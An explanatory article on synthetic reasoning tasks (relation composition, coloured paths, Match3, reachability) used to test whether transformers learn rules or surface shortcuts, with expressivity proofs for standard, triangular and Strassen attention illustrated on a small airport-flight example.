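# Synthetic Reasoning Tasks as Tests of Whether Transformers Learn Rules or Surface Patterns

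## The question and the terms needed to follow it

Synthetic reasoning tasks are artificial problems whose correct answers a short program can compute. Researchers train small neural networks on these problems to find out whether the networks learn a rule or only patterns in the training examples. These networks are now mostly transformers, the design used in large language models.

*Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Urrutia and colleagues, 2025) illustrates one such task with academic papers. A model receives a table showing which researchers in a group have written a paper together. For each pair of researchers, it must output yes if the two have a co-author in common and no otherwise. A program can solve the task by checking the other researchers one at a time and answering yes as soon as it finds one who has written with both.

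A trained model might do something equivalent to that search, or it might count each person's co-authors and output yes when both counts are high. On random tables, the counts predict the answer well, even though they carry no information about who the co-authors are. Suppose 20 researchers pair up at random, and Ana and Eva, who have never written together, have six co-authors each. The chance that they share at least one is about 95 percent. With one co-author each, the chance would be about 6 percent. Counting gives the wrong answer if Ana's co-authors all work in Lisbon and Eva's all work in Oslo, because both counts are high but the two share no co-author. It also gives the wrong answer for two students who have each written a single paper with the same supervisor, because both counts are low but the students share a co-author.

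A model that counts and a model that searches can both score well on random tables, so they are hard to tell apart without looking inside them. This raises the more general question of what a high score on fresh examples from the training distribution does and doesn't prove.

The *ground-truth label* of an example is its correct answer, computed by an exact algorithm rather than judged by a person. An *algorithmic solution* is a computation that gives the correct answer on every valid input up to a stated size, such as searching for a common co-author. A complete list of stored answers would also qualify, but 20 researchers form 190 pairs, so there are 2^190 possible tables, far more than any network could store. A *shortcut*, such as counting co-authors, is a prediction rule that often gives the correct answer on the training distribution but fails on some valid inputs.

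The *training distribution* is the procedure that generates the training examples, including how often it produces each kind. *In-distribution evaluation* scores a model on fresh examples from the same procedure, such as new random tables. *Out-of-distribution evaluation* scores it on examples from a different procedure for which the correct rule stays the same, such as tables with two departments that never collaborate.

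The two evaluations can give nearly opposite results. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers to decide whether a path of any length joins two nodes of a graph. The models classified every pair of nodes correctly on almost all fresh random graphs. They almost never did so on graphs made of two separate chains, or of two separate groups in which every node links to every other node in its group. In a simplified transformer, Ye and colleagues traced the problem to a component that predicts a connection when both nodes have many neighbours, which is similar to counting co-authors.

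### How a transformer computes and learns

A neural network is a large collection of simple units joined by links, each with an adjustable number called a weight. A transformer is a neural network that takes its input as a sequence of *tokens*, which in a language model are words or pieces of words. In the co-author task, each pair of researchers can have its own token, set to 1 if the two have written together. The model turns each token into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that encodes what the token is and its position in the sequence.

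*Attention* moves information between tokens. From the embedding of each token *i* the model computes three further lists of numbers, a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i, by multiplying the embedding with three matrices of weights. The amount that token *i* takes from token *j* is

a_ij = softmax_j (q_i · k_j / √d),

where d is the length of the embedding and the softmax function turns raw scores into positive numbers that add up to one. Token *i* then receives the weighted sum of all the values, Σ_j a_ij v_j. One such computation is a *head*. A *layer* runs several heads side by side, each with its own matrices, and passes the combined result through a small conventional network. Most transformers stack layers, so that a second layer works on what the first one gathered.

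Each attention score depends on just two tokens, but the co-author question involves three: the pair of researchers being asked about, an entry linking one of them to a third person, and an entry linking that person to the other. Kozachinskiy and colleagues consider this mismatch a basic reason such tasks are hard for the standard transformer.

The weights start out as random numbers. In each step of training, the model produces answers for a batch of examples, a formula called the loss measures how far those answers are from the labels, and *gradient descent* shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This repeats many thousands of times. Researchers then score the model on a *test set*, examples they kept out of the *training set*. Training uses the labels but not the rule that produced them, so a set of weights that searches and a set that counts have the same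 loss if they give the same outputs on the training examples.

This is why researchers separate *expressivity*, what an architecture could compute if someone chose its weights freely, from *learnability*, what it learns to compute from data. A proof that no suitable weights exist would explain a model's failure, but if they do exist, training is the suspected cause. *Making Transformers Solve Compositional Tasks* (Ontañón, Ainslie and colleagues, 2021) cites an early and rather extreme example with an older kind of network. Suitable weights existed, and accuracy on the training examples was almost perfect, yet only about 2 percent of 50,000 training runs passed 80 percent accuracy on new combinations. The graph experiment fits the same pattern. Ye and colleagues proved that their simplified two-layer transformer can handle every graph whose connected nodes lie at most nine steps apart, which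 includes two chains of ten nodes.

### Composition and the dispute over systematicity

Composing means combining known parts by a rule to make something new. For example, applying the relation "has written with" twice gives "shares a co-author with". Similarly, someone who knows what "jump" and "jump twice" mean, and then learns a new verb, "jax", can work out what "jax twice" means.

The argument over whether neural networks can do this goes back to Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 paper *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. Connectionism was the usual name for theories that model the mind as a neural network. Fodor and Pylyshyn observed that anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". Human abilities come in related groups like this, a property they called *systematicity*. Someone who learned English by memorising an enormous phrase book would lack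 it, because they could learn either sentence without the other. Systematicity follows if thoughts consist of reusable parts in a definite structure. The networks of the time learned associations from frequencies, and nothing in their design required "John" to be the same part in both sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that a network could at best describe how a symbol-using mind is implemented.

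*How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts a reply by Aizawa that a machine can compute over separate symbols for John, Mary and loving, and represent John loving Mary, yet be unable to represent Mary loving John. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), who defend the 1988 argument in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, grant that one can contrive a symbol system with such gaps. But they point out that the gaps require extra rules, whereas the full set of related representations comes by default.

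Later experiments turned the argument into a test. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands such as "jump around right" that a network must translate into sequences of actions. The paper appeared at a machine-learning conference in 2018 and concerns recurrent networks, an older design that reads a command word by word. What makes SCAN useful is that the same commands can be divided into training and test sets in several ways:

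| What the test commands demanded | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random selection from the same pool | 99.8% |
| Longer action sequences than any in training | 20.8% |
| Combinations with "turn left", a command shown only on its own | 90.3% |
| Combinations with "jump", a command shown only on its own | 1.2% |

The networks did better on "turn left" than on "jump" because they had seen the left-turn action in many contexts. Commands like "walk left" also make the agent turn left, while the jumping action occurred only with the bare command. But one network with about 90 percent accuracy on "turn left" could translate "jump right and turn left twice" and not "jump right and turn left", a gap that is hard to imagine in a person.

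*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued within a year that SCAN does not necessarily test for the strong generalisation its designers hoped to measure. The basic result still carried over to transformers. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) reported that an ordinarily trained transformer made no errors on the random division but failed on 99.27 percent of the "jump" combinations. They then varied word meanings between training episodes, so the network had to work them out from a few examples in its input. The error on "jump" fell to 0.22 percent, but the error on longer action sequences stayed at 100 percent. In a related task with an invented language, the best network matched the algebraic rule every time, compared with 80.7 percent for human participants, and Lake and Baroni declared the 1988 challenge met.

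Goodale and Mascarenhas dispute this on two grounds. First, they tested the most accurate of the published networks on 100 randomly generated queries in the invented language used for its evaluation, trying each query with every assignment of words to colours. The network scored perfectly on 51 queries and zero on 25. It could learn a word meaning "repeat two to eight times", the range used in training, but not one meaning "repeat nine times" or even "repeat once". This shows that the network depends on its training range, but nobody has given people the same new queries, so we don't know how humans would compare. Second, Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted an explanation of why systematic minds are systematic, and good behaviour does not supply one. A learner could memorise a language of only four sentences as a list and behave perfectly, but the list would not explain why a learner who knows one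 of the sentences also knows the others.

Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, take nearly the opposite view. They argue that large language models combine ideas far more freely than earlier networks did, that people also follow rules imperfectly, and that the remaining gap is smaller than ever. Part of the disagreement comes from using "systematic" in two senses. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) separates systematic outputs from systematic internal representations, and notes that Fodor and Pylyshyn meant the representations. Test scores directly measure only outputs. To learn whether a transformer searches for the shared co-author, researchers must either design inputs on which searching and counting give different answers or look inside the model.

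### Why researchers use artificial tasks

Such questions are hard to settle on a large language model because its developers first train it on a huge amount of text (*pretraining*), and outsiders generally do not know what that text contains. When the model answers a question that seems to require combining two facts, it may have combined them, or the answer may have been in the text. Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*, give this as their reason for working with invented functions on short strings of symbols. A small transformer that starts from random weights learns only from data the experimenters generated, so they know exactly which combinations are new to it.

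The labels are also exact, so nobody has to judge whether an answer is good enough, and an unexpected error comes from the model, not an annotator. A program can generate as many examples as training requires, and the experimenter can set the difficulty by choosing the number of researchers, the density of the co-author table or the length of the path.

Controlling how examples are divided into training and test sets may matter most. Ontañón and colleagues assembled twelve compositional datasets and found that transformers reach nearly 100 percent accuracy on most of them as long as both sets come from the same distribution. Exact tasks also let researchers work out in advance where a shortcut could produce a correct answer. For example, the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two factors, so a model can get it right without carrying out the multiplication. *Faith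 and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) verified that language models of that period picked up such patterns.

Despite these advantages, synthetic tasks are far from ordinary language. SCAN has a vocabulary of 13 words and one correct translation for each command, whereas English has idioms and words whose meaning depends on the words around them. A network that fails to recombine SCAN commands might still cope with English, where a new word soon appears in many different contexts. Success on a clean artificial rule also doesn't show whether a network can handle exceptions.

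The models also differ greatly from those in ordinary use. Pretraining can change a network's inductive biases, the assumptions that lead it to prefer one solution over another when both fit the data. Griffiths and colleagues argue that pretrained networks can therefore favour rule-like solutions that the same kind of network would not find if trained from scratch. A small transformer's preference for counting co-authors is thus weak evidence about a large one. Many of the experiments also require an immediate answer. Ye and colleagues deliberately exclude chain of thought, the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer, even though these steps let a transformer compute things it otherwise could not.

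## Choosing a task: relation composition, coloured paths and reachability

The co-author question belongs to a small family of tasks that differ in what a model must do to reach the answer. Nearly all of them can be illustrated with one example small enough to solve by hand. The example has five airports, numbered 1 to 5, with one-way flights from 1 to 2, 1 to 3, 2 to 4, 3 to 4 and 4 to 5. These flights define a relation R, written as a table whose entry R_ij, in row i and column j, is 1 when there is a flight from i to j.

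| From / to | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Following a pointer and searching for a middle element

In *function composition*, the model receives two functions g and h and a starting element x, and must output h(g(x)). A function is a relation whose matrix has exactly one 1 in every row, so it maps each element to one element. The labelling algorithm looks up g(x), then looks up the value of h at that element.

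The flights do not form a function, because airport 1 has two departures and airport 5 has none. Dropping the flight from 1 to 3 and letting 5 point to itself gives a function f with f(1) = 2, f(2) = 4, f(3) = 4, f(4) = 5 and f(5) = 5. If g and h are both f, the answer for x = 1 is f(f(1)) = f(2) = 4.

Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, introduced the task in a form close to ordinary language. The input lists everyone's mother, then everyone's profession, and ends with a question such as "What does John's mother do for a living?" Each step has only one place to look, so the task requires no search and isolates the ability to use the result of one lookup to make the next.

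Even so, a guess can do well. In the airport example, two steps along f lead to 5 from four of the five starting points, so someone who always answered 5 would be right for those four. The graph walks used as a test case in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (Wu, Hu and Zhang, 2026) don't have this weakness. The model must follow a function for eight steps, but the function is a permutation, meaning that exactly one element points to each element, so each element is the answer for exactly one starting point.

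The form of the question also affects what a score shows. Kozachinskiy and colleagues turned function composition into a yes-or-no task by asking whether f(f(0)) equals 0 for a function with 25 to 30 values. Random guessing gets about half of these questions right, but it would succeed less than 5 percent of the time if the task were to name the element. Every question also starts from 0, so a perfect score is no evidence that the model could start from any other element.

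*Relation composition* lifts the restriction to one 1 per row. Given two relations A and B on m elements, the label for the pair (i, j) is

(B ∘ A)_ij = OR over k of (A_ik AND B_kj).

The labelling algorithm uses the same search as for a common co-author. For each pair (i, j), it tries k = 1 to m until both entries are 1. This takes at most m³ checks, or 125 for five airports.

When A and B are both R, the task is to decide whether you can get from i to j in exactly two flights. The answer is yes for 1 to 4, because k = 2 and k = 3 both work. It is no for 1 to 5, because airport 1 has flights only to 2 and 3, and neither has a flight to 5. Of the 25 pairs, only 1 to 4, 2 to 5 and 3 to 5 give a yes. The answer for 1 to 2 is no because the direct route is only one flight.

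This task isolates the search over all possible middle elements. The answer is yes if any k works, so answering no requires ruling out every k. As with co-authors, counts can't replace the search. The pairs 2 to 5 and 4 to 2 each have one departure from the first element and one arrival at the second, but the answer is yes only for 2 to 5.

A two-layer transformer can solve function composition, so Kozachinskiy and colleagues devised relation composition, which they saw no way to solve with any fixed number of layers. Duvvuri, Ekbote and colleagues (2026) reused the task in *Interleaved Head Attention* and added a three-step version, in which the label is yes if some k and l satisfy R_ik = R_kl = R_lj = 1. In the airport example, only the pair 1 to 5 meets this condition.

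### Matching on a colour or a sum

In both kinds of composition, the second step starts where the first one ended. The *coloured-path query*, which Kozachinskiy and colleagues call quotient binary relation composition, breaks that link. Every element k has a colour col(k), and the label for (i, j) is yes if there are two elements k1 and k2 such that

A_i,k1 = B_k2,j = 1, col(k1) = col(k2) and k1 ≠ k2.

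The labelling algorithm tries every pair (k1, k2) for every pair (i, j). In the airport example, a colour can stand for a city. Suppose airports 1 and 5 serve one city, airports 2 and 3 serve another, and airport 4 is the only one in its city. The task is then to decide whether a traveller can get from i to j with two flights and a change of airport in between.

Four answers differ from those of ordinary composition:

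- From 2 to 5 and from 3 to 5, the answer changes from yes to no. Both journeys land at airport 4 and leave from it again, and its city has no other airport.
- From 4 to 2 and from 4 to 3, the answer changes from no to yes. The traveller lands at 5, crosses the city to airport 1 and flies on from there.

The pair 1 to 4 stays a yes, because the traveller can land at 2 and leave from 3.

Every airport is in the same city as itself, so without the condition k1 ≠ k2, a traveller who stayed at the same airport would count as having made a match. Every yes answer from ordinary composition would remain, and colours could only add more. A model that ignored colours and composed R with itself would then give two wrong answers out of 25 instead of four. If every airport had its own city, the task without the condition would be the same as ordinary composition, while with the condition every answer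 would be no.

The task is also a composition of three relations. Let T relate two elements if they are different and have the same colour. A coloured path is then a step in A, a step in T and a step in B. The input never lists T, so the model has to derive it by comparing colours. The task isolates this matching on an attribute. Graph databases, which store records as nodes joined by labelled edges, answer related queries. A user can request all pairs of nodes joined by a path whose labels follow a pattern, such as a flight, then a transfer, then a flight, or any number of ferries followed by one flight.

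Kozachinskiy and colleagues separated the two middle elements so that the task would not match the structure of triangular attention. This alternative to standard attention computes its result for the pair (i, j) by combining the entries (i, k) and (k, j) for every k. Because the shared middle element is built into the architecture, success on relation composition may be due more to the design than to training. In a coloured path, the entries (i, k1) and (k2, j) have no element in common, so the built-in pattern no longer fits.

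The experiments use a special case, in which B is R with its rows and columns swapped and pairs with i = j don't count. The question becomes whether i and j have flights to two different airports in the same city. For the five airports, every answer is no. Airports 2 and 3 come closest because both fly to airport 4, but the condition k1 ≠ k2 requires two different airports.

*Match3* has no table. *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2023) defines it on a sequence of whole numbers p_1, ..., p_n and a modulus m. The label at position i is yes if there are positions j and k for which p_i + p_j + p_k is a multiple of m. For the numbers 1, 4, 5, 8 and 9 with m = 10, the label is yes for the first three because 1 + 4 + 5 = 10. It is also yes for 8, because positions may repeat and 8 + 1 + 1 = 10. It is no for 9, because no two numbers in the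 sequence add up to 1 or 11.

A program can label position i by testing all pairs (j, k). It can also go through each j once and look up whether the number that would complete the sum occurs in the sequence. *ENTP* (2024) describes both methods for a closely related counting task. The lookup needs about n steps instead of n², but uses more memory. Both algorithms are correct, so perfect answers would not show which one a model had learned.

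Small changes to the definition alter the labels. Kozachinskiy and colleagues exclude the number 0 from their formal version because three copies of it always sum to 0. *Triangle Multiplication Is All You Need For Biomolecular Structure Representations* (2025) requires three distinct elements and a single answer for the whole sequence. Requiring distinct elements would change the label of the 8 in the example to "no". Accuracies on "Match3" from different papers are therefore not always comparable.

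Match3 isolates the comparison of three items at once, with no chain to follow, but it is a debatable choice of task. Peng and colleagues wanted a task closer to what people use transformers for, so they turned to function composition. Sanford and colleagues themselves suspect that language modelling rarely needs three-way comparisons, because most practical problems can be broken down into pairwise ones.

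### Paths of any length

All the chains so far have a fixed number of steps, but in *reachability* the label for (i, j) is yes if a path of any length leads from i to j. One way to compute these labels is repeated composition, which starts with the pairs in R, adds the pairs two steps apart, then those three steps apart, and so on until a round adds nothing new. The result is the *transitive closure* of R. In the example with five airports, five pairs are connected by a direct flight, three more by two flights, and the pair (1, 5) by three, so the transitive closure has nine pairs.

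Ye and colleagues instead define the label through powers of a matrix A. This is the table with a 1 in every diagonal entry, as if each node had an edge to itself (a self-loop). Entry (i, j) of A^k counts the k-step walks from i to j, including those that use self-loops to stay at a node. An entry above zero therefore means that j is at most k steps from i. Without self-loops, it would mean that some walk from i to j takes exactly k steps.

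For airport 1, the rows are:

| Steps | to 1 | to 2 | to 3 | to 4 | to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A² | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| A³ | 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 2 |

The 2 in the last column counts the routes 1–2–4–5 and 1–3–4–5. The label records only whether the number is positive. Self-loops also make every airport reachable from itself, which adds five yes answers to the nine above. In the plain transitive closure those five would be no, because no sequence of these flights returns to its starting airport.

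Three steps are enough here because no shortest path is longer than that. The longest shortest-path distance between connected nodes is the graph's *diameter*. A graph with n nodes has a diameter of at most n − 1, so a program that doesn't know the diameter can safely take n − 1 steps. It can also save work by squaring A to get A², then squaring A² to get A⁴, which covers four steps with two multiplications.

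Five pairs of airports show how far the tasks differ on the same flights and cities:

| Pair | Exactly two flights | Two flights, changing airport | Any number of flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | no | no | yes |
| 1 to 4 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 to 5 | yes | no | yes |
| 4 to 2 | no | yes | no |
| 1 to 5 | no | no | yes |

Reachability isolates the problem of an unbounded number of steps. An ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers, but the question looks the same whether the answer takes one step or fifty. Peng and colleagues connect reachability to reasoning in general with a task they call derivability. In this task, the nodes are partial solutions to a problem, the edges are legal single steps, and the question is whether any chain of steps leads from a starting point to a finished solution.

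The difficulty of the task depends on whether the edges have a direction. Ye and colleagues use undirected graphs, in which every connection works both ways. If all five flights ran in both directions, every airport could reach every other and all 25 answers would be yes. A program can handle an undirected graph by sorting the nodes into connected groups once, then answering yes for any two nodes in the same group. This doesn't work for directed graphs, because 1 can reach 5 while 5 cannot reach 1. *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* (Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues, 2024) places undirected connectivity in an easier class than directed reachability, for which its transformer constructions are much larger. A transformer's success on undirected connectivity is therefore weak evidence that it can solve directed reachability.

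### What the model reads and what it must output

An experimenter must also choose whether to put the graph in the input or store it in the model's weights. The tasks above put it in the input, so each example can use a new graph. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) instead uses a single graph stored in the weights. Each fact links one entity to another through a labelled relation, and no two relations leaving an entity have the same label. A two-step question gives only a starting entity and two labels, so the model must use facts stored in its weights to name the entity at the end.

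When every input contains a new graph, a model can't succeed by remembering old answers, but it never has to recall anything either. With a stored graph, the test must use new combinations of facts from training. A wrong answer may then mean that the model failed to combine two facts or that it never learned one of them, so the experimenter must also test each fact separately. A question about the birthday of Chopin's father relies on stored facts unless the prompt says who his father was and when he was born, as in an example that Peng and colleagues discuss.

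The input graph also has to be converted to tokens. Kozachinskiy et al. and Duvvuri et al. flatten the table into one token per pair of nodes, so 20 nodes take 400 tokens. Ye et al. use one token per node, containing that node's whole row. Sanford, Fatemi et al. use one token for each node and each edge, so a graph with 20 nodes and 15 edges takes about 35 tokens. An edge list is compact when there are few edges, but a token's position no longer indicates which pair it describes, so the model has to match the node names itself.

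The input format can change which task is hard. With one token per pair, a two-step question involves three tokens, but a standard attention score compares only two. With one token per node in an undirected graph, each token can hold its node's row of the adjacency matrix, and the dot product of two rows is the number of neighbours the two nodes share. A single attention score can compute this dot product if the embedding is long enough to hold a whole row. A high score on "composition" in this format therefore doesn't show that a model could do the same with one token per pair.

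It is also easy to make simple mistakes with data formats. In the formal definition of the coloured-path query, each token includes the colours of its two elements, but the published pseudocode for the dataset saves only the table and the labels. Anyone who rebuilds the data from the pseudocode has to add the colours to the input, since the labels depend on them.

The model may have to answer one query or fill in the whole table at once. For one query it can ignore most of the graph, but for a full table it must do every search in the same pass. Accuracy on full tables can mean the share of single answers that are correct (*per-label accuracy*), which Kozachinskiy and colleagues report, or the share of graphs with every entry correct (*exact-match accuracy*), which Ye and colleagues use. In the composition table for the five airports, 22 of the 25 answers are no, so a model that always outputs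 no gets 88 percent of the single answers right but still gets the table wrong.

Finally, the experimenter can ask for the answer alone or for the path as well. A model asked only for the answer can reach it in different ways. Wu and colleagues trained looped transformers, which run the same layers several times, and supervised only the final node of each eight-step walk. When they read out predictions after every loop, the predictions advanced mostly one node per loop on some walks and mostly two on others, even within the same model.

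Letting a model write out its steps changes the task. Once it has written that Turing was born in London, it needs only one more lookup to find his country of birth. A correct answer then shows that the model can follow the procedure with written notes, which is less demanding than composing two facts in a single pass. However, written steps allow a stricter check, because a program can compare each one with the table. The program should accept any valid path, since 1–2–4–5 and 1–3–4–5 are equally good routes from airport 1 to airport 5. Unreachable pairs have no path to write, but leaving them out means the model never has to decide whether a path exists.

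## Checking that the model could solve the task in principle

It is useful to check, before training a model, whether any choice of weights would let it solve the task. If none would, more data and longer training can't help, and a low score isn't evidence about how the model learns. The check also helps interpret high scores. If no weights let a model compute common co-authors on every table, but it still gets 95 percent of the answers right on new tables, we can conclude without looking inside the model that it is using a shortcut.

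Kozachinskiy and colleagues proved an impossibility result of this kind for transformers with one layer of standard attention. They measured a model's size as the largest of the embedding dimension d, the number of heads H, and the number of parameters in the small output network that turns the result of attention into an answer. They showed that this size must grow with the input, even if the model calculates with infinitely many digits.

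### Why one layer of standard attention is too small

In the example of Ana and Eva, there are m other researchers who might have written with both. We can represent Ana's co-authors as a list of m zeros and ones, with a 1 for each researcher she has written with, and Eva's in the same way. Ana and Eva share a co-author if both lists have a 1 in the same place. Computer scientists call the problem of checking this *set disjointness*.

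Any model that solves relation composition can also solve set disjointness. Ana's list goes in the first row of table A and Eva's in the first column of table B, both starting after the corner entry. All other entries, including the corners, are 0. The label for the pair (1, 1) is then the answer. Tables with k elements fit lists of length m = k − 1.

The proof first splits the input, keeping Ana's list as the input and treating Eva's list as a set of parameters. Each possible list of Eva's then gives a rule that turns any list of Ana's into a yes or a no. Suppose there are three candidates, Ben, Cleo and Dov, and Ana has written with exactly one of them. If Eva has written with Ben and Dov, the answer is yes when Ana's contact is Ben, no when it is Cleo and yes when it is Dov. Eva's eight possible lists produce all eight possible patterns of answers across these three cases.

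The *VC dimension* of a collection of yes-or-no rules is the largest number of inputs on which the rules can produce every pattern of answers. In this example it is 3, and with m candidates it is m. Kozachinskiy and colleagues define the *splitting VC dimension* of a task as the largest VC dimension you can get by dividing the input into two parts.

The next step is to see how little of Eva's list gets through a head. The softmax weights are exponentials of the attention scores, divided by their sum. The query comes from the token that has to give the answer, and this token is the same in every case, so each exponential depends on only one other token. The terms can therefore be sorted by whose list they come from, and the head's output is

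(α(Ana) + β(Eva) + γ) / (λ(Ana) + μ(Eva) + ν).

The terms γ and ν come from tokens that never change. In the numerator, α, β and γ are vectors of d numbers, while λ, μ and ν are single numbers. However long Eva's list is, it can affect the answer only through β and μ, which together hold d + 1 numbers per head, or H(d + 1) numbers across H heads.

If we let these numbers take any real values, even ones that no actual list could produce, the model can only become more powerful, so it must still be able to produce all 2^m patterns. The calculation that remains after the exponentials is short and uses only additions, multiplications, divisions and comparisons with zero. A 1995 theorem by Goldberg and Jerrum limits the VC dimension of such a calculation to a polynomial in the number of parameters and the number of operations. A model that stayed small as m grew would eventually be unable to produce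 all the patterns, so its size must grow at least as fast as some fixed power of m.

Infinite precision doesn't get around this. A single real number can store Eva's whole list in its digits, but the output network would then have to extract the right digits, and a small network can't perform enough operations to do that for a long list.

Peng and colleagues had earlier proved a limit for function composition with a different tool, *communication complexity*, the study of how many bits two people must exchange to answer a question when each knows only part of the input. In the fraction above, someone who knows only Eva's list could work out β and μ for every head and send them to someone who knows Ana's, who could then finish the calculation. If each number has p bits, the message has H(d + 1)p bits. This must be at least m, because the receiver could use the message to test each candidate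 in turn and recover Eva's whole list.

For one head with d = 16 and 32-bit numbers, the message has 544 bits, so this argument rules out only lists longer than 544. With unlimited precision it rules out nothing, a gap that Kozachinskiy and colleagues closed. The older argument still has the advantage of holding for an output network of any size, whereas the VC argument works only if that network is small.

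The VC method also covers function composition and Match3. For function composition, the input is g(1), the parameters are all n values of h, and the question is whether h(g(1)) equals 1. Setting each value of h to 1 or 2 produces every pattern of answers, so the splitting VC dimension is at least n. For Match3 on n numbers, the dimension is at least about n/2, provided the modulus is about twice the sequence length.

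All of these results apply to a single layer. In a second layer, the tokens may already contain information from both halves of the input, so the terms of the fraction no longer separate.

### Attention that compares three tokens

One remedy is to replace the standard score, q_i · k_j / √d, with one that can involve more than two tokens. Bergen, O'Donnell and Bahdanau proposed *triangular attention* in 2021 for inputs that form a table. If x_ij is the token for the pair (i, j), its formulas are

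a_iℓj = softmax_ℓ (q_iℓ · k_ℓj / √d), output_ij = Σ_ℓ a_iℓj (V₁x_iℓ ⊙ V₂x_ℓj).

V₁ and V₂ are matrices of weights, and ⊙ multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry. *Third-order attention*, which Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky studied in their paper on Match3, works on any sequence. Token i gives a weight to every pair of tokens j and ℓ:

a_ijℓ = softmax_jℓ (q_i · (k_j ⊙ k′_ℓ) / √d), output_i = Σ_jℓ a_ijℓ (v_j ⊙ v′_ℓ).

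Kozachinskiy and colleagues introduced *Strassen attention*, which also weights pairs of tokens but builds each score from three ordinary dot products. It computes lists f, g and h from the tokens and sets

a_ijk = softmax_jk ((f_i · g_j + g_j · h_k + h_k · f_i) / √d), output_i = Σ_jk a_ijk (v_j ⊙ v′_k).

Three pairwise comparisons are enough for relation composition. Suppose the model has to decide whether two flights lead from airport i to airport j. For a possible first flight from r to s and a possible second flight from t to u, the construction uses the score

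−(i − r)² − (s − t)² − (u − j)² + A_rs + B_tu.

The score reaches its maximum of 2 only if the first flight leaves from i, the second leaves from where the first one landed and ends at j, and both flights exist. In the example with five airports, the journey from 1 to 4 scores 2 with the flights 1 to 2 and 2 to 4. For the journey from 1 to 5, no combination scores more than 1. The best existing flights, 1 to 3 and 4 to 5, lose a point because the first lands at airport 3 and the second leaves from airport 4.

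A large multiplier makes the softmax put nearly all its weight on the highest-scoring combination, and a tiny extra term breaks ties. The output network then checks whether that combination meets all the conditions.

For coloured paths, the construction compares the colours of s and t instead of their numbers and adds a small bonus when s and t are different elements. The traveller from 4 to 2 can now land at 5 and leave from 1. The traveller from 2 to 5 can still score 2 on the main part of the score by using airport 4 for both landing and leaving, but the output network rejects this because s and t are the same element.

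Third-order attention can copy any Strassen score if it has three times the width and a coordinate that always equals 1. It adds the products f·g·1, 1·g·h and f·1·h, so the Strassen solutions also work with third-order attention. The table shows what one layer can do when its size stays constant as the number of tokens n grows. The times in the table omit a factor of d.

| Attention | Time | What one layer can solve |
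|---|---|---|
| Standard | n² | None of the four tasks |
| Triangular | n^1.5 on a table, n³ on a sequence | Relation composition, but not coloured paths |
| Third-order | n³ | All four |
| Strassen | n^2.25 | All four |

Function composition and Match3 come as sequences, so triangular attention can't run on them until something turns them into tables.

Triangular attention fails on the coloured-path query because the query's two middle elements can be different. Kozachinskiy and colleagues proved this with a set of inputs equivalent to a travel problem. A traveller wants to get from airport 1 to airport 2 through one of several cities, each with an arrivals airport and a departures airport. Flights from 1 go only to arrivals airports, and flights to 2 leave only from departures airports. The journey is possible if some city has both a flight from 1 and a flight to 2, so deciding whether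 it is possible is set disjointness again.

Triangular attention processes one middle airport ℓ at a time. If ℓ is an arrivals airport, the entry (1, ℓ) may vary, but (ℓ, 2) is always 0. If ℓ is a departures airport, (ℓ, 2) may vary, but (1, ℓ) is always 0. No term contains information about both flights, so the head's output separates into the same kind of fraction as before and the VC argument applies. Adding standard heads to the layer doesn't help, because their outputs separate in the same way.

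### What Strassen attention costs

Third-order attention has to compute a separate score for each of n³ triples. Strassen attention avoids this because the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials. If X_ij is the exponential of f_i · g_j / √d, and Y and Z contain the exponentials for the other two dot products, then the sum of all the weights for token i before normalisation is

Σ_jk X_ij Y_jk Z_ki = (XYZ)_ii.

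This is a diagonal entry of a product of three n × n matrices. The numerator requires a similar product for each of the d coordinates, so the total time is O(n^ω · d). Here ω is the matrix multiplication exponent, the smallest number for which a computer can multiply two n × n matrices in about n^ω steps.

When Kozachinskiy and colleagues wrote their paper, the best known bound on ω was 2.372. *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, reports that OpenAI lowered the bound to 2.25 in October 2026. In November, OpenAI proved that no method using only the four arithmetic operations can do better, so ω is exactly 2.25.

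For a table with 400 tokens, n³ is 64 million and n^2.25 is about 716,000. But the fastest matrix multiplication methods have such large constant factors that ordinary software doesn't use them. The experiments with Strassen attention ran on a standard library. The practical advantage is that the model works with matrices of 160,000 entries, which graphics chips multiply efficiently, rather than 64 million separate scores.

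The new lower bound does not prove that Strassen attention needs n^2.25 steps, because it applies to exact multiplication of arbitrary matrices. The matrices in Strassen attention come from short lists of numbers, and an approximate result would be enough.

### Reachability and the number of layers

For reachability, the number of layers matters more than the form of attention. Repeatedly squaring the table doubles the distance covered in each round, so a graph with five nodes needs at most two rounds, one with 20 nodes needs at most five, and one with a million nodes needs at most 20. If a fixed number of layers can carry out each round, a transformer needs a depth proportional to the logarithm of the number of nodes.

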